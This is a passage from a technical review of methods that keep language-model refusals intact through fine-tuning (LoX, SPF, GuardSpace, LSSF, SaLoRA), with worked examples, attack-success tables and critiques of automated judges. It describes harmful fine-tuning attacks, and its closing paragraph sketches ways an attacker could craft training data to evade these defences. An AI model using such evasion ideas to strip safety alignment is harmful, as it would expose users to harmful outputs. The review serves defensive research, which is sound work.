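Projection works only if whoever fine-tunes the model chooses to use it, and a developer who publishes a model's weights can't control that choice. *LoX* (Perin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) instead changes the weights before release and freezes none of them.

LoX (low-rank extrapolation) needs the model from before and after alignment. Let D be the change that alignment made to a matrix, and let Uₖ hold the k strongest output directions of D. The developer releases

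W_LoX = W_base + D + αUₖUₖᵀD

which enlarges the leading part of the alignment update. If D = diag(4, 3, 0), with k = 1 and α = 1.25, the 4 becomes 9 and the 3 stays the same. For LLaMA 2 7B, six directions were enough to reproduce the aligned model's refusals, so the team used k = 6. These directions need not be exclusive to safety, as the dispute over safety subspaces shows.

Perin and colleagues also propose a measure of how far later fine-tuning undoes alignment. If F is the change from fine-tuning, they compute

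R_align = ‖UₖUₖᵀD‖ / ‖D‖

R_ft = ‖UₖUₖᵀ(D + F)‖ / ‖D + F‖

and take the ratio R_ft / R_align. A value below 1 means that the leading alignment directions make up a smaller share of the total change than before. It doesn't necessarily mean that fine-tuning has undone them, as three possible changes to D = diag(4, 3, 0) show:

| What fine-tuning does | F | D + F | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undoes half the leading part | diag(−2, 0, 0) | diag(2, 3, 0) | 0.69 |
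| Adds a change elsewhere | diag(0, 0, 12) | diag(4, 3, 12) | 0.38 |
| Reverses the leading part | diag(−8, 0, 0) | diag(−4, 3, 0) | 1.00 |

The ratio is lowest where fine-tuning undoes nothing and perfect where it reverses the leading part. The team measured it in LLaMA 2 7B models aligned with four different amounts of data and then fine-tuned on GSM8K. The ratio was always below 1, and models with higher ratios lost less safety. But those models had also received more alignment data, which could explain both their higher ratios and their smaller loss of safety. LoX raises R_ft by design, so the higher values after LoX are not separate evidence of how it works.

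The attack results are better evidence. The next table covers the LLaMA 2 7B model with the most alignment data.

| Fine-tuning data | Attack success without LoX | With LoX |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 11% | 0% |
| Alpaca | 32% | 9% |
| Dolly (general instructions) | 52% | 7% |
| Examples that give the model an obedient identity | 84.3% | 42.3% |
| Openly harmful examples | 63% | 9% |

GSM8K accuracy was 37.1% without LoX and 36.5% with it. LoX's safety benefit shrank under heavier training. When Perin and colleagues chose the most helpful model from several Dolly runs, attacks succeeded 60% of the time without LoX and 33% with it, and the models scored 3.03 and 2.89 for helpfulness, respectively. At the highest learning rate they tried on GSM8K, LoX gave no safety benefit.

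LoX's effect also depends on how well the model was aligned before fine-tuning. In the LLaMA 2 model with the least alignment data, LoX raised the success rate of the obedient-identity attack from 69.3% to 81.3%. On Mistral 7B, it hardly helped after training on Alpaca. Small gains may be noise, because each rate seems to come from only 100 AdvBench prompts, and the paper gives both 33% and 47% for what appears to be the same model without LoX after GSM8K training. Raising α too far made the models produce nonsense.

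Perin and colleagues think LoX works by moving the model into a flatter region, where a given change to the weights affects refusals less. Watts and colleagues similarly found that pretraining a model into a flatter region reduces later forgetting, although the two teams changed the starting weights in very different ways.

### Removing conflicting gradients during training

*Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compares the gradient of the task loss with that of a safety loss, which is low when the model refuses. In Llama 3.1 8B, the ten largest singular components of each gradient held 85% of its squared size for safety, 45% for mathematics and 35% for code. Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B showed the same pattern.

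Some of this difference may come from the similar wording of refusals, as in Guo and colleagues' comparison with science questions. The similar wording could also explain why a single refusal gives nearly the same main directions as a whole batch. Refusals are also short, and the rank of a weight matrix's gradient from one text cannot exceed the number of tokens in that text.

The team reports that safety and task gradients often point in opposing directions, even for harmless tasks. The evidence for a systematic conflict on harmless data is weak, because the similarity between the gradients fluctuates around zero during training, as it would for unrelated gradients. The opposition was strong when the training data was harmful.

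Their defence, safety-preserving fine-tuning (SPF), checks for conflict at every step:

1. Compute the task gradient Gᵤ from a batch of training examples, and the safety gradient Gₛ from one fixed harmful request with a refusal.
2. Multiply the two gradients entry by entry and add up the results. If the sum is zero or positive, use the task gradient unchanged.
3. If the sum is negative, the step would raise the safety loss. Find the k strongest output directions Uₖ of Gₛ in each matrix and use Gᵤ − UₖUₖᵀGᵤ instead.

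A small example shows what the third step removes:

```
Safety gradient     Task gradient     Gradient used

(  1   0 )          ( -1   3 )        (  0   0 )
(  0   0 )          (  2   1 )        (  2   1 )
```

The sum is −1, so the two conflict. SPF removes the whole first row, including the 3, which did not harm the safety loss. This removes more than the conflict, but the excess is small when k is around 10 in a matrix with 4,096 output directions. However, setting k to 100 or 1,000 lowered mathematics accuracy.

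The table gives results after five passes through the data. Attack success is the percentage of harmful instructions in the HEx-PHI test set that got a harmful answer. The task score is accuracy for mathematics and overlap with the reference answer for code.

| Model and training data | Attack success: before / ordinary training / SPF | Task score: ordinary training / SPF |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics | 1.5 / 7.6 / 0.0 | 84.9 / 84.7 |
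| Llama 3.1 8B, code | 1.5 / 28.5 / 0.0 | 98.3 / 98.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 100 harmful examples | 1.5 / 95.5 / 1.9 | – |
| Mistral 7B, mathematics | 23.6 / 29.4 / 1.8 | 51.5 / 51.5 |
| Mistral 7B, code | 23.6 / 34.5 / 4.2 | 85.6 / 85.1 |
| Mistral 7B, 100 harmful examples | 23.6 / 98.5 / 24.0 | – |

Fine-tuning on harmless data with SPF left Mistral far safer than it was before, which a method that only preserved safety would not do. This is probably because SPF blocks steps that make refusal less likely but keeps those that happen to make it more likely, so the model gradually becomes more inclined to refuse. Attack rates and exam scores can't show whether it also starts refusing harmless requests. A test on harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones would help.

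Zhang, Ma and colleagues prove a limit on how much the safety loss can rise, but this guarantee is weaker than it looks. It assumes that each filtered step is perpendicular to the safety gradient, and removing the ten strongest directions leaves some of that gradient in place. One refusal is also only a stand-in for safety in general. Finally, the proof uses plain gradient descent, while the experiments use AdamW, which can turn a filtered gradient back towards the directions that SPF removed.

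### Fixed and re-estimated directions

GuardSpace, WSR-Tune and *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) all compute their protected directions once, before training. The last also adds a separate constraint on activations. SPF recomputes its directions whenever it finds a conflict. Springer and colleagues argue that sensitive directions move as the weights change, which seems to favour SPF.

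It applies less to GuardSpace. If that projector were exact, the inputs from the sampled prompts would never change in any layer, so the directions computed at the start would remain correct for those prompts. Re-estimating them would matter only because the projector is approximate and the sample is incomplete. SPF's directions come from a gradient, which depends on the current weights, so nothing would keep them correct if they were computed only once.

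There is also some evidence that safety directions are stable during fine-tuning. Zhou, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *LSSF*, report this for the safety subspace they find in a chat model's activations. They use the subspace to repair fine-tuned models by adding back the part of a safety update that lies along the original directions. After LoRA training on news classification, the repair raised refusals on AdvBench from 9% to 100% in Qwen2.5 7B, while accuracy stayed at about 91%. The repair could still work if the directions had moved somewhat, because a large enough push towards refusing might not need to be precise.

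Comparing the GuardSpace and SPF results can't settle this question, because the two teams used different models, data and judges. A direct test would run SPF twice on the same data, once recomputing the directions and once keeping those from the first step, and compare refusals at equal task accuracy.

### Judges, prompts and attackers

Nearly all these safety scores come from automated judges. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that models trained on multiple-choice or yes-or-no questions often replied to harmful requests with a single letter or word. Llama Guard, a safety classifier, marked many of these meaningless replies as unsafe. A second judge, which checked only whether the model had complied, sometimes disagreed with Llama Guard even on ordinary text.

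The same problem could also affect Zhou and colleagues' results. Their news classifiers learned to output topic labels, and answering a harmful request with "Sports" is neither refusing nor helping. Such answers may partly explain the low refusal rates before repair. Their unrepaired Llama 3.1 models also have identical refusal rates after two different classification tasks on each of the three safety tests, which suggests a copying error.

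For SPF, the paper reports two safety measures, an attack success rate from a classifier and a harmfulness score from 1 to 5 from GPT-4. In almost every row, the harmfulness score is within 0.02 of one plus four times the attack success rate (as a fraction). Two separate judges would produce this pattern only if they agreed on almost every answer and GPT-4 gave almost only 1s and 5s. The harmfulness score therefore adds little independent support.

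Independent tests of projection have given mixed results. SaLoRA, an earlier method, projects LoRA updates away from activations on safety prompts. In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a 3-billion-parameter Llama model refused 82% of harmful requests before harmless fine-tuning, 95% after plain LoRA and 99% after SaLoRA. When 5% of the training data was harmful, attacks succeeded 94% to 96% of the time after LoRA, and 84% of the time on Llama and 88% on Qwen after SaLoRA. The GuardSpace team could not get SaLoRA to perform as well as any of the defences they reported, and left it out of their results.

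A defence that keeps a model safe when the fine-tuning data is poisoned may do badly when the data is harmless. *SafeTuneBed* (2025), a benchmark, compared LoRA with Lisa, a defence that alternates between safety examples and the user's data. With 30% harmful examples mixed into Alpaca, attacks succeeded 18.6% of the time after Lisa and 38.5% after LoRA. On harmless data, Lisa was less safe than LoRA. The GuardSpace experiments show the same reversal for a version of Lisa that starts from a chat model.

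The main experiments on GuardSpace, LoX and SPF all use open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial systems. SPF has the broadest attack tests. After training on code with SPF, Llama 3.1 resisted most of nine kinds of jailbreak, and the strongest ones succeeded in 13% to 18% of cases. But those attacks target the finished model through its prompts. A harder test would let the attacker design the training data to get around the defence. The attacker could try to evade GuardSpace by phrasing harmful requests so unusually that their inputs fall outside the sampled directions, or SPF by looking for examples that weaken refusals generally without conflicting with the one refusal it checks.
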